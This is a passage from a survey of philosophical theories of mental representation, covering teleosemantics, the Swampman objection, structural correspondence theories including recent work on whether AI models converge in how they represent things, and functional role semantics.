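Most of the debate concerns a few simple organisms. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues described recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They placed the frog with one eye facing the inside of a metal hemisphere and moved small objects across the inner surface using magnets on the outside. One type of fibre responded strongly when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field and moved about there, but not when the general lighting changed. The researchers then lined the hemisphere with a colour photograph of grass and flowers. These fibres did not respond when the photograph moved, even with a fly-sized spot attached to it, but they fired when the spot moved across the photograph.

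Lettvin and his colleagues suggested that these fibres detect bugs. Their stimuli were dummies, so the experiment shows that being edible makes no difference to whether the fibres fire. It cannot show whether the firing represents something edible.

Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments on toads, which began in the 1960s, separated the effects of shape and direction of movement. A toad sat in a glass cylinder while a dark strip of card circled it, and Ewert counted how often the toad turned to follow. When strips moved lengthwise, like a worm, toads turned more often for longer ones, up to a limit. When the same strips moved with their long side upright, an arrangement Ewert called the anti-worm, toads turned less often for longer ones and soon ignored them. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eyes, showed a similar preference for worm-like movement.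 Damage to the nearby thalamus removes the selectivity, and the animals then try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

In 1986 Dretske introduced the example of ocean bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. These bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium upwards into oxygen-rich water, where it dies, and this looks like a very simple case of misrepresentation.

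### Four versions of the theory

*Dretske.* In his later work, Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He still holds that one thing indicates another only if, given the background conditions, the first makes the second certain. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a state gains its function when learning recruits it to cause a movement because of what it indicates. If conditions later change, the state can occur without the thing it is supposed to indicate, and it then misrepresents.

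Dretske saw that this leaves the bacterium's case unsettled. Its magnets might have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, in which case the bar magnet causes an error. But they indicate that water only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so that might equally be their function. The bar magnet changes the field, and the bacterium follows the new field correctly. Adding a second sense, such as sensitivity to light, would not help, because the state might then indicate *this field direction or less light*.

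In 1986 Dretske concluded that internal states have determinate content only in creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, since for them there is no fixed list of nearer causes that the state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is finite because all learning stops at death. The requirement also denies determinate content to innate sensory states. In 1988 Dretske kept the learning requirement only for content that can explain behaviour.

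Dretske's requirement of certainty still rules out errors while a state is gaining its function. Ruth Millikan objects instead that a visual system cannot have the function of maintaining a correlation across a whole population. Her own visual system, for example, cannot have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems respond only to red.

*Millikan.* In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan derives a state's content from the systems that use the state rather than from what causes it. She calls these systems its consumers. The consumers of a beaver's tail slap are the beavers that dive for cover in response. Inside a frog, the consumer is the system that aims and shoots the tongue. On some past occasions, the consumer, guided by the state, did something that helped to preserve consumers of its kind. The state's content is the condition that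 had to hold for the state to be useful on those occasions. Snapping fed frogs only when there was frog food where they snapped, so the state means that there is frog food there. Similarly, the bacterium's magnets mean that there is less oxygen in the direction they point.

Frogs also needed gravity and oxygen to benefit from snapping. Millikan excludes such conditions from the content because they do not vary with the frog's states. Different states direct the tongue to different places, and the same rule maps each state to food in a different place, whereas gravity is the same for all of them.

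David Papineau's theory, which also dates from 1984, starts with desires. Selection favoured the ability to form a certain desire because the desire brought about a certain result, and the desire is for that result. A belief is true under the condition that guarantees that the action it prompts will satisfy the desire behind that action. For example, a hungry person goes to the fridge because of some belief. Going there will satisfy the desire for food only if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

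Papineau now states the idea more generally. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition under which B will achieve E. Frogs probably have no desires of the relevant kind, since the information that guides their snapping is not available to the systems that guide their jumping. But the frog's prey-catching system still has a purpose, which is to catch flying insects. If the frog catches an insect but fails to swallow or digest it, some other system has failed. The state that the prey-catching system responds to therefore represents a flying insect. Applied to the bacterium, the method suggests the content *less oxygen that way*, because the steering mechanism's specific job is to get the bacterium to water with less oxygen.

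Like earlier causal theorists, Neander holds that a state represents one of its causes, but she uses function to determine which one. A sensory system can have the function of entering a particular state in response to a particular cause, and the state then represents that cause. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that ancestral animals had. A frog's eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. For toads, the relevant features include the worm-like relation between shape and direction of motion. On the same principle, the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

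Neander must explain why the frog's state does not represent the pattern on its retina, which also causes the state. She answers that the state represents the small dark thing because selection favoured responding to the retinal pattern *as a means* of responding to that thing, and not the other way round.

| Theory | Frog's state | Bacterium's magnets | Is a snap at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
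| Dretske | Unsettled without further learning | Unsettled between field direction and oxygen-free water | Unsettled |
| Millikan | Frog food there | Less oxygen that way | Yes |
| Papineau | Flying insect there | Less oxygen that way | Yes |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing there | Direction of local magnetic field | No |

Neander's theory still allows for error. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus misrepresents when it snaps at a large hand. But on her theory, a healthy bacterium beside a bar magnet makes no mistake, whereas Dretske had hoped to show that it misrepresents.

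### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

Fodor argued in 1990 that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. Suppose flies and small dark moving things are the same objects in the frog's natural surroundings. If snapping at flies helped the frog, then snapping at small dark moving things helped it just as much, so we can describe the function either way. If content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it in natural terms.

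The usual reply is that selection is a causal process. Pumping and thumping always occurred together in hearts, but only pumping caused animals to leave more offspring, so selection favoured hearts *for* pumping. Fodor then turned to properties that necessarily go together, such as having three sides and having three angles. Defenders can reply that if these properties have the same causal powers, they are one property that people can think about in two ways, and that if their causal powers differ, selection can distinguish them.

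But the distinction between pumping and thumping does not determine whether the content is *small dark moving thing* or *food*, since both were causes of the frog's success. The frog caught flies by responding to small dark things, and it got food by catching flies. Neander made this point with a gene in an antelope. The gene changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which improves its oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope climb to better summer pasture, which makes it healthier and more likely to breed. Selection favoured the gene for every one of these steps, and none is a side effect like thumping.

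Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, follows Manolo Martínez in describing a trade-off between two readings of a frog's internal state. Suppose that the frog snaps at 100 small dark moving things, of which 80 are edible. If its state means *small dark moving thing*, it is true all 100 times, but the frog gets a meal only 80 of those times. If it means *food*, it is true only 80 times, but the frog gets a meal every time it is true. The first reading makes the state as reliable as possible, and the second makes its truth as useful as possible. Both facts are part of the history of selection, and nothing in that history makes one more important than the other.

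Theories that tie content to usefulness tend to make contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, or from eating a healthy one when a crow is about to eat the frog. If the content includes everything that success requires, the frog's state means something like *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Neander asks whether a male hoverfly that chases an infertile female has misrepresented her, since the chase could never have produced offspring. Millikan later required that the animal be able to detect whatever its state represents, but Martínez argues that, in the relevant sense of "detect", animals can detect these very specific conditions too.

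Papineau's appeal to specific functions excludes the crow, because avoiding crows is not the prey-catching system's job. Bergman replies that it does not exclude poison, because no other part of the frog has the job of making sure that caught insects are safe to eat. The prey-catching system's function might therefore be to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects.

Neander's approach tends in the opposite direction, towards treating the light on the retina as what a visual state represents. Several critics have argued that her distinction between means and ends does not solve this problem. Her theory also does not directly cover representations of future events, which cannot yet have caused anything, though she offers it only as an account of sensory content. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, quotes her modest aim of solving "the part of Brentano's problem that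 is within reach".

Neander's and Millikan's theories can assign very different contents to the same state, as Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives one of them a brain state that red things cause. Its descendants enjoy red and climb a hill every dawn to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, while Millikan's implies that it represents an area free of snorf. Pietroski finds Millikan's implication incredible, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would happily approach a red flag in a crowd of them.

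Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state need not represent what causes it. If it had to, a tortoise could never represent something as food, since nutritional value is invisible. Papineau's better answer is that the example conflates two kinds of creature. If the state only sends kimu up the hill at dawn, *free of predators* is not such a strange content for it. If the kimu can also use it to find apples or avoid blood, then redness is the condition that matters to all these activities, and teleosemantics can agree that the state represents red. This suggests that a state's content becomes more determinate as an animal finds more uses for it.

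*How Frogs See the World* proposes to ask which contents fit the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour, a test that does not depend on intuitions about frogs. Neander claims that this test supports her view. Vision scientists generally hold that a visual system represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents anything hidden, such as whether they are nutritious. Her claim is persuasive for the early stages of vision, but less so for the signal that triggers the tongue strike, because any explanation of why frogs have that signal must mention food.

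One could also accept that the frog's state has no single content. Bergman observes that philosophers cannot agree even on which answer a good theory should give, and thinks the best explanation is that there is no fact to agree on. The state could still have content, just as "bald" has a meaning despite having no sharp boundary. Bergman also argues that the inferences a human belief takes part in can make its content more determinate. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* warns that, on this view, many unconscious states in the human brain would probably lack determinate contents too, which does not fit well with cognitive science.

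Millikan (2024) returned to the frog example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, complaining that the very large literature on it has spread a distorted and oversimplified picture of teleosemantics. The complaint has some merit. We don't independently know what a frog thinks, so a theory that leaves this open has not obviously failed. It would fail if it also left open whether a person ordering lunch is thinking about food or about small dark shapes.

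### Thoughts that no ancestor had

Selection can explain a state's content most directly when the thing represented affected survival. This is plausible for food and predators, but less so for democracy. Quarks raise a different problem because they have always been everywhere, so no ancestor did better by responding to them in one place rather than another. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes such evolutionarily novel contents as the basis of a common objection to teleosemantics.

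The difficulty is greatest for theories that assign content to whole beliefs and desires. Somebody might want to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, and probably nobody has wanted this before. If a desire gets its content from a history of selection for that very desire, this one has no content the first time it occurs. Papineau can say that the new desire combines concepts whose contents come from older desires. He must then explain why some desires get their content in this way and others directly from selection.

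Millikan answers with what she calls derived functions. Selection favoured mechanisms in the octopus that match its skin to its surroundings. When an octopus settles on a sea floor unlike any its ancestors met, its skin may form an entirely new pattern. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there, because the mechanisms do their job by producing it. Similarly, a mechanism for learning to recognise faces can give a new state the function of recognising one particular person. This account works well for learning that follows a settled principle, as learning to recognise faces may, but nobody has yet shown in detail how it would work for the concept of democracy.

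### Swampman

Donald Davidson described the best-known objection to theories of this kind in 1987, though he was discussing his own view of thought, which is historical but does not appeal to selection. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys him and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. The argument against teleosemantics goes as follows:

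1. A state has content only if it, or a mechanism that produces or uses it, has a selected function.
2. Nothing has a selected function without a history of selection.
3. Swampman has no history of selection.
4. Therefore none of Swampman's states has content.
5. But some of Swampman's states do have content, since he is physically just like a person who is thinking.

The first three premises entail the fourth statement, which contradicts the fifth. Most critics keep the fifth and reject the first. Davidson himself rejected the fifth. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) quotes the passage in which he denies that his replica can recognise his friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place".

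The argument needs the fifth premise to claim only that some of Swampman's states are true or false in the ordinary way. It doesn't require him to match Davidson in every respect. He cannot remember Davidson's childhood, because he wasn't there, and the house he goes home to isn't his own. If the content of a thought about water depends on which liquid the thinker has dealt with, he cannot yet think about water either.

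Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why teleosemanticists deny even this. Suppose a replica of a man appears just as the man is having a heart attack, and both clutch their chests. The man's heart is malfunctioning, because hearts are for pumping blood. But nothing has given the replica's organ a function, so there is no standard by which it is failing. Teleosemanticists say the same about the replica's brain, and conclude that without a standard of correctness, the replica's states cannot be true or false.

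Many people would accept this about hearts but resist it about minds because of consciousness. If experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman has a sensation of red when he looks at a tomato, and it presumably seems to him that something is red. This seeming appears to have content. Dretske replied that experience depends on content, so Swampman has neither experience nor content. A teleosemanticist who rejects this conclusion must explain how Swampman can have the sensation without representing anything as red.

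#### Is an imaginary case relevant?

Neander suggests that the intuition about Swampman comes from our habit of assuming a function wherever we see intricate organisation. The habit serves us well in nature, where anything so organised is the product of selection. She and Millikan also compare content with water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people would have called an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted the same "water", and they would have been wrong if it was not H₂O. Teleosemantics is likewise a theory about the underlying nature of real thoughts, and selection might be part of that nature even though this is not obvious.

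Millikan adds that the members of a *real kind* must resemble one another for a reason, so that what we learn about some of them is a guide to the others. Human beings are alike because they descend from common ancestors and selection keeps them alike, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. We can still predict his behaviour from his physical structure, but that prediction relies on physics and not on his belonging to the same kind as people.

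Fodor objected that a science should classify things by their causal powers, and Swampman has the same causal powers as Davidson. But by that rule, a dialysis patient's failed kidneys would not count as kidneys, and doctors need to classify them as kidneys that have failed. In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) discusses the related worry that evolutionary history explains how a system came to exist, not how it works now.

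Papineau argues that Swampman is irrelevant as long as he remains imaginary, just as imaginary molecules are irrelevant to chemistry. He concedes that real creatures of this kind would be evidence against teleosemantics, especially if there were many of them.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been real creatures whose inner states had no history of selection. Representation must have begun at some time. Peters considers the first animal to acquire a certain inner state through a mutation. Some feature of its surroundings activates the state, which makes the animal do something that helps it survive. Its offspring inherit the state and behave in exactly the same way. Teleosemantics can give the state content in the offspring, where it has a short history of selection, but not in the parent, where it has no such history. Peters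 points out that gradual evolution does not remove the problem, because some animal still took the first step, however small.

The mutant case answers the complaint that Swampman is imaginary, but it is less troubling than Swampman. Swampman seems to write philosophy, and it is hard to believe that he means nothing by it. The mutant is a very simple animal with one new reflex, and it does not seem absurd to say that the reflex worked by luck in the mutant and had a function only in its descendants.

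#### Can Swampman acquire content?

Millikan and Neander hold that Swampman cannot even learn, because learning depends on mechanisms that evolution has given functions. He could go through the same motions as a learner, but this would produce only "replica" beliefs. Lalor thinks this is too strict, because evolution gives states content by bringing them into a stable relation with an environment, and something else could do the same much faster. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand about to wave away a fly. If there is no fly, the movement soon stops, but if there is one, his eyes and hand follow it, and his behaviour continues because it fits what is there. Lalor holds that the states controlling his hand are by then about the fly.

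Nicholas Shea gives a more cautious answer in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In his theory, a function can also come from learning through feedback or from a behaviour's contribution to an individual's own survival. Swampman's states have no content when he first appears. But once he has reached for bread, eaten it and so become more likely to reach again, feedback has stabilised his behaviour, and the states that guide it can have content. The states of Peters's mutant could also acquire content during its lifetime if its new response keeps it alive.

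Shea's answer keeps the main advantage of teleosemantics, that a record of success supplies a standard for failure. It also limits the counterintuitive result to a short period at the start of Swampman's existence. Anyone certain that Swampman thinks from the first moment will still object, but it is hard to see what real case could support that certainty.

### Does the theory presuppose a user?

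Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics explains what representations are about but not how anything first became a representation. Wu was prompted by language models, which perform well without clearly having made that transition, but the argument is general. It concerns states that stand for something, that a system uses according to what they stand for, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.

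Wu accepts that natural selection involves no representation. But selection can give a state content only if the state already guides another part of the system, the consumer, in an organised way. Wu argues that a system that uses states as guides already represents, so teleosemantics cannot explain where the first representing system came from.

The obvious reply is that a consumer can be very simple. Millikan does not seem to require that it be a cognitive system. A mutation might connect a light-sensitive cell to a muscle by accident, so that shadows make an animal flinch. At first, the cell's activity merely causes the flinch. If flinching saves the animal and its descendants from predators, selection retains the connection because shadows tended to accompany predators. This explanation does not require that the muscle was already using the cell's activity as a representation. Mann and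 Pain make a related point against Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that teleosemantics can account for content. Mann and Pain distinguish a mere correlation between a state and the world from a correspondence that the state has the function of maintaining.

This reply explains how a state could come to have a condition of success, but Wu's second requirement is that the system's use of a state depend on what the state is about. The muscle contracts because of the electrical signal that reaches it, and it would contract in the same way if the connection had no history. The dependence Wu requires is much easier to recognise in an animal that can combine the state with others and use it for several purposes.

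## Structural correspondence theories

Causal and teleosemantic theories mostly explain what a single internal state is about. Structural theories instead hold that states in a brain or a machine can get their content from a match between the relations among those states and the relations among things in the world. Similarly, the dot for Cardiff on an unlabelled map looks like every other dot, but it stands for Cardiff because of its position among the others.

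### Relations that match

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a formal definition. A relation V among vehicles structurally corresponds to a relation H among things if and only if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle so that, for every pair of vehicles *v*₁ and *v*₂,

V(*v*₁, *v*₂) holds exactly when H(f(*v*₁), f(*v*₂)) holds.

On a map with a scale of one centimetre to ten kilometres, the vehicles are dots, and f assigns a city to each dot. Two dots are less than 5 cm apart exactly when their cities are less than 50 km apart. The matching relations can also differ in kind, as when a weather map uses colours to represent temperatures.

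Structural theorists claim that such a match sometimes helps determine what the vehicles represent. It does not always do so. If someone printed a list of names and announced that larger type means a taller person, the sizes would represent heights only because of the announcement.

### Place cells

The rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. One might fire only in the top right corner of a box and another only halfway down the left side, so together they accurately record where the rat is. Shea points out that this does not yet amount to a map. Each cell could represent a place through its own correlation with that place, and adjacent cells in the hippocampus do not stand for neighbouring places.

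Place cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another, which makes them more like a map. When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take, and these tend to lead to places where it has found food or seen someone put food.

This evidence suggests that rats use the sequences to plan routes. For simplicity, Shea supposes that a rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and follows the shortest, although he thinks the real search probably explores many routes at once. There is better evidence that the sequences occur than that rats choose routes this way. A sequence that comes before a journey could reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain, so the most direct test would be to alter the sequences and see whether the rat's route changes.

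### The case for structure

In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, Swoyer argues that we can draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation because the two share structure. For example, a driver can use a map and a ruler to find out which of two towns is nearer without visiting either, because distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground. The word "Cardiff" shares no such structure with the city, so measuring the word reveals nothing about the city.

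Robert Cummins invented a toy car that works on the same principle. As the wheels turn, they pull a card through the car, and a pin running along a winding slit in the card steers the front wheels. The car has no sensors, but if it starts in the right place and the bends in the slit match those in the track, it reaches the end without hitting the sides. The match explains the car's success, even though the bends in the track don't cause the car to turn.

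Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, treats error as a mismatch between content and target. He holds that structure fixes the content and function fixes the target. Suppose a chess program is considering a series of moves and needs to represent the position they would lead to. It mistakenly represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The target is the position the moves would produce, and the content is the stalemate.

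O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, also base content on resemblance between relations. On such views, a representation can match its target more or less closely, so misrepresentation comes in degrees. A map that gets a river's course slightly wrong may still be fairly accurate, whereas a sentence with the same mistake is simply false.

In his chapter *More about Error*, Cummins distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. A field mouse may do better with a fast visual system that often takes crows for hawks than with a slower one that makes fewer mistakes. Cummins concludes that theories should not define accuracy as usefulness, because we could then no longer say that accuracy sometimes takes more time or other resources than it is worth. Teleosemantics can also allow for frequent false alarms, as with vervet monkeys' eagle calls, but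 structural theories more easily explain how one representation can be closer to the facts than another.

### Newman's problem

The main objection to structural theories is that matching structures are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world.

Suppose a system has three internal states, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we want to know which stands for Swansea, which for Cardiff and which for London. The cities lie in that order from west to east. There are six ways to pair the states with the cities. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can put the states in any order and call the result a relation among them. For each pairing, the last column of the table gives the order that makes "comes before" among the states match "is west of" among the cities.

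| State *a* | State *b* | State *c* | Matching order of the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swansea | Cardiff | London | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| Swansea | London | Cardiff | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| Cardiff | Swansea | London | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| Cardiff | London | Swansea | *c*, *a*, *b* |
| London | Swansea | Cardiff | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| London | Cardiff | Swansea | *c*, *b*, *a* |

Every pairing preserves the structure, so we cannot tell from structure alone which state stands for which city. The states could be paired in the same way with any other three things, such as a small, a medium and a large fish.

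Suppose we allow only physical relations among the states, such as the order in which they fire, and they always fire in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Then only the first pairing matches "is west of". But the last pairing matches "has more people than", since London is larger than Cardiff and Cardiff is larger than Swansea, so we also need a reason to choose one relation among the cities over another. Shea considers allowing only natural relations, both among the states and among the things they represent, but he thinks this would exclude too much and would need its own justification.

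*Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (Millikan, 2021) makes a similar objection to Cummins, who treats a particular map as simply having or lacking the same structure as Chicago. The map has indefinitely many parts and relations, and until we know which of them count, there is no fact about whether it matches. With a suitable reading rule, the chess program's data could match any position on the board. Knowing the target, the position the program *needs* to represent, does not solve this problem because it does not tell us whether the program has succeeded.

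Millikan's solution is that selection or learning has designed the users of a representation to read it according to a particular rule. Cummins thinks a representation can be correct even if its user cannot read it, for instance because it is upside down, which Millikan finds peculiar. Her solution fixes the rule but makes structure less important. If the user's history determines which correspondence counts, selected function explains much of what structural theorists wanted structure to explain.

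### Correspondences that a system uses

Shea replies to Newman's problem by counting only correspondences that a system uses. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already match the towns and rivers of India under some mapping, but the Survey of India was still a huge undertaking because it produced a match that people could use. Shea requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and that the corresponding relation among the things they represent matter to what the system does.

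This excludes many accidental matches. We could put the vervets' alarm calls in an order that matches how high off the ground eagles, leopards and snakes usually are. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to the sound of that call without comparing it with the others, so the ordering represents nothing.

A honeybee that has found nectar dances at an angle that shows other bees which way to fly, and rotating the dance changes the indicated direction by a corresponding amount. Millikan regards this as a good example of structure among possible representations. Shea replies that a bee follows one dance and does not compare it with others. He thinks the dance represents the direction of the nectar because it correlates with that direction, not because the range of possible dances matches the range of directions.

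### Shea's theory

Shea builds this requirement into a general theory of content, which starts from what a system achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces *robustly* and that some process has *stabilised*. An outcome is robust if the system produces it from various starting points and despite disturbances. It is stabilised if having produced it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. As in Shea's answer to Swampman, the stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival.

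A bacterium that changes direction when it meets a harmful chemical survives to do so again, so this behaviour would have a function even without its evolutionary past. The processes that produce task functions can conflict, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres in its brain. Pressing the lever gains a task function but does nothing for the rat's survival. Deliberate design can supply task functions too, but Shea sets it aside when explaining original meaning.

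A system performs its task by relying on relations between its internal states and the world, which can be correlations or structural correspondences. For example, a robot moves along a line to a charging point at position *t*, and an internal register *r* normally matches the robot's own position. The robot calculates δ = *t* − *r*, uses δ to set the speed of its wheels and stops when δ reaches zero. If the charger is at 10 and a fault makes *r* read 10 when the robot is at 8, the robot stops two units short. The register represents the robot's position because its correlation with that position explains how the robot normally reaches the charger. When the robot stops short, the register's misrepresentation of its position explains the failure.

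In general, a state's content is the condition whose relation to the state directly explains how the system performs its task function. The word "directly" excludes conditions that matter only because they correlate with something else. For example, if the brightness of the floor varied from place to place, the rat's cells might correlate with brightness. But that correlation would explain how the rat finds food only because brightness indicated location.

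Suppose a rat has learned to return to a place where it once found food. It can get there from different starting points, and the food has reinforced the behaviour, so getting there is a task function. The theory then assigns two kinds of content. Each place cell represents a location, because it correlates with that location and the rat uses the correlation to find its way. Activation between two cells represents their locations as close together, assuming that the rat uses these links to choose a short route. If two cells activated each other although their locations were far apart, the rat would misrepresent the distance, which could explain why it took a long way round.

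The example also shows how structure can give a cell content when correlation doesn't. According to Shea, a new cell that joined the network without responding to any location itself would still represent one because of its links with the other cells, like an unlabelled dot on a map.

Real correspondences are approximate, so several may fit about equally well. As a rough test, Shea asks which one would most improve the system's performance if it were more exact. In a 2016 experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues, people learned to change one cartoon bird into another by adjusting its neck and legs. Distances between their patterns of brain activity matched differences between the birds in both neck and leg length. A closer match with leg length alone would have helped them less than a closer match with both, so similarity in both respects is the better candidate for the content. The test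 may still leave several close candidates, and Shea accepts that content is then indeterminate among them.

Shea (2022) replies to three critics. Robert Rupert thinks Shea takes too narrow a view of what the cognitive sciences explain, because they also study systematic effects that are neither successes nor failures at a task. Elisabeth Camp asks what makes something a structural representation, and the answer matters a great deal in the case of the honeybee. John Krakauer objects to positing representations where the behaviour can be explained without them.

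Krakauer's objection seems strongest for the robot, since its registers and wiring are enough to predict every movement. Shea answers in the book that such a description misses a pattern, because the robot reaches the same place from many starting points and these journeys share a relation to the charger. This answer is more convincing for a rat, which can take many routes and cope with many obstacles, than for a device that moves along a line. Shea deliberately limits the theory by setting aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, so he does not claim to explain what makes someone's thought a thought about democracy.

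### Do large models converge on one picture of reality?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as AI models grow larger and more capable, they come to represent things in the same way. It reports this convergence even between models trained on text and models trained on images, and suggests that the models converge because they are all approximating the same reality. If so, it might be possible to learn what a model's states are about from the structure it shares with other models.

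Their evidence comes from *kernel alignment*. Researchers give pictures to an image model and the matching captions to a language model. For each model, they calculate how similar its activation vectors are for every pair of inputs. The table of similarities is called a kernel, and two models are aligned if their tables match. For example, both might have similar vectors for a cat and a dog but a very different one for a teapot. The tables can match even if the models have different numbers of units. Alignment is therefore a structural correspondence between two sets of vehicles, whereas a structural theory of content requires a correspondence between vehicles and the world.

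In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that model size distorts this evidence through both width and depth. Width is the number of values *d* in an activation vector. Centred kernel alignment is a common measure that compares whole tables, and the score that two unrelated models get on it by chance grows roughly in line with *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

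To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer went with their pictures, and recalculated the best score each time. They counted only how far the real score exceeded a threshold that shuffled scores rarely pass. They then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pictures and their texts, using 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. The correction reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

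With a different measure, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. For each input, this measure takes the ten inputs with the most similar vectors in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. The overlap expected by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. More capable language models thus share more nearest neighbours with vision models, but there is little evidence that the distances between inputs also match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neighbour overlap is one of the weakest kinds of match, whereas the original hypothesis requires one of the strongest.

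Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even strong similarity between two networks would not fix what either is about. Similarity cannot distinguish a correct representation from a shared mistake, since two networks that both grouped whales with fish would align well on whales. It also cannot solve the disjunction problem, because states that track animals may equally track how people photograph and describe animals. Landau and Keren take the results of Gröger and colleagues to show that this problem has practical consequences, but chance similarity is a separate problem. Shuffling can correct for chance, but the disjunction problem would remain even if none of the measured similarity were due to chance.

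A defender of Huh and colleagues could compare the models to independent witnesses. If systems with different designs and training data arrive at the same structure, the best explanation may be that the world has that structure. This is a reasonable argument, although the models are not fully independent, since people produced both the texts and most of the pictures used to train them. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only that a correspondence with the world exists, which, given Newman's problem, does little to determine what the models' internal states represent.

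On Shea's theory, we would also have to show that later processing in each network depends on these similarities, and that this dependence helps explain how the network performs its task. Landau and Keren ask for the same kind of evidence and question whether it makes sense to assess a network's content apart from any particular task. A vision model might use the closeness of its cat and dog vectors to sort pictures by appearance, while a language model might use the same closeness to predict which words follow "cat" and "dog". The shared structure could then represent similarity in appearance in the vision model and similarity in word use in the language model.

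## Functional role theories

A vision model and a language model could contain the same structure but use it for different jobs, which suggests that content comes from use. According to functional role theories, a state gets its content from its role in perception, inference and action. On this account, the mouse's firing is about cats because the sight or smell of a cat triggers it, it combines in certain ways with the mouse's other states, and it makes the mouse freeze.

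Philosophers also call functional role theories conceptual role semantics or inferentialism. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes the approach as extending the older idea that a word's meaning is its use. The extension covers symbols inside a brain or a computer, and it includes the effects a symbol would have in other circumstances as well as its actual effects.

### The case for roles

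Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, treats a symbol's conceptual role as one part of its total causal role. He compares it to the *culinary* role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that involve human dining and leaves out, for example, what herring eat and flee from. Similarly, a symbol's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decision and the like. Two people's symbols may therefore have the same conceptual role even if one person draws a conclusion more slowly than the other.

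One argument for functional role theories is that thoughts about the same thing can have different effects. When Ned Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he leaps aside. If he believed he was Napoleon, he might calmly think "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Both thoughts attribute the same danger to the same man, so the difference must lie in their roles, since thoughts containing "I" have a special connection to the thinker's own movements.

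The approach also explains what it is to learn a word. Fodor had argued that people learn a word by guessing at its definition in terms they already understand. Since most words have no such definition, he concluded that the learner must already have a mental symbol with the same meaning. For Block, a child acquires the concept of a dog when some symbol in the child's brain comes to function in the right way, which does not require already having the concept.

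### Why "and" is the best case

Causal theories have trouble with "and" because nobody ever comes across an *and*. A role theory can explain its meaning by the inferences people make with it. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, gives the standard ones:

1. Accepting P and accepting Q together lead a thinker to accept "P and Q".
2. Accepting "P and Q" leads the thinker to accept P.
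3. Accepting "P and Q" leads the thinker to accept Q.

Suppose these steps never lead from truth to falsehood. Then the first rule requires "P and Q" to be true whenever both parts are true, and the other two require it to be false whenever either part is false. These requirements cover all four combinations of truth and falsehood, and together they give exactly what "and" means. We can show this without referring to anything outside the thinker's head.

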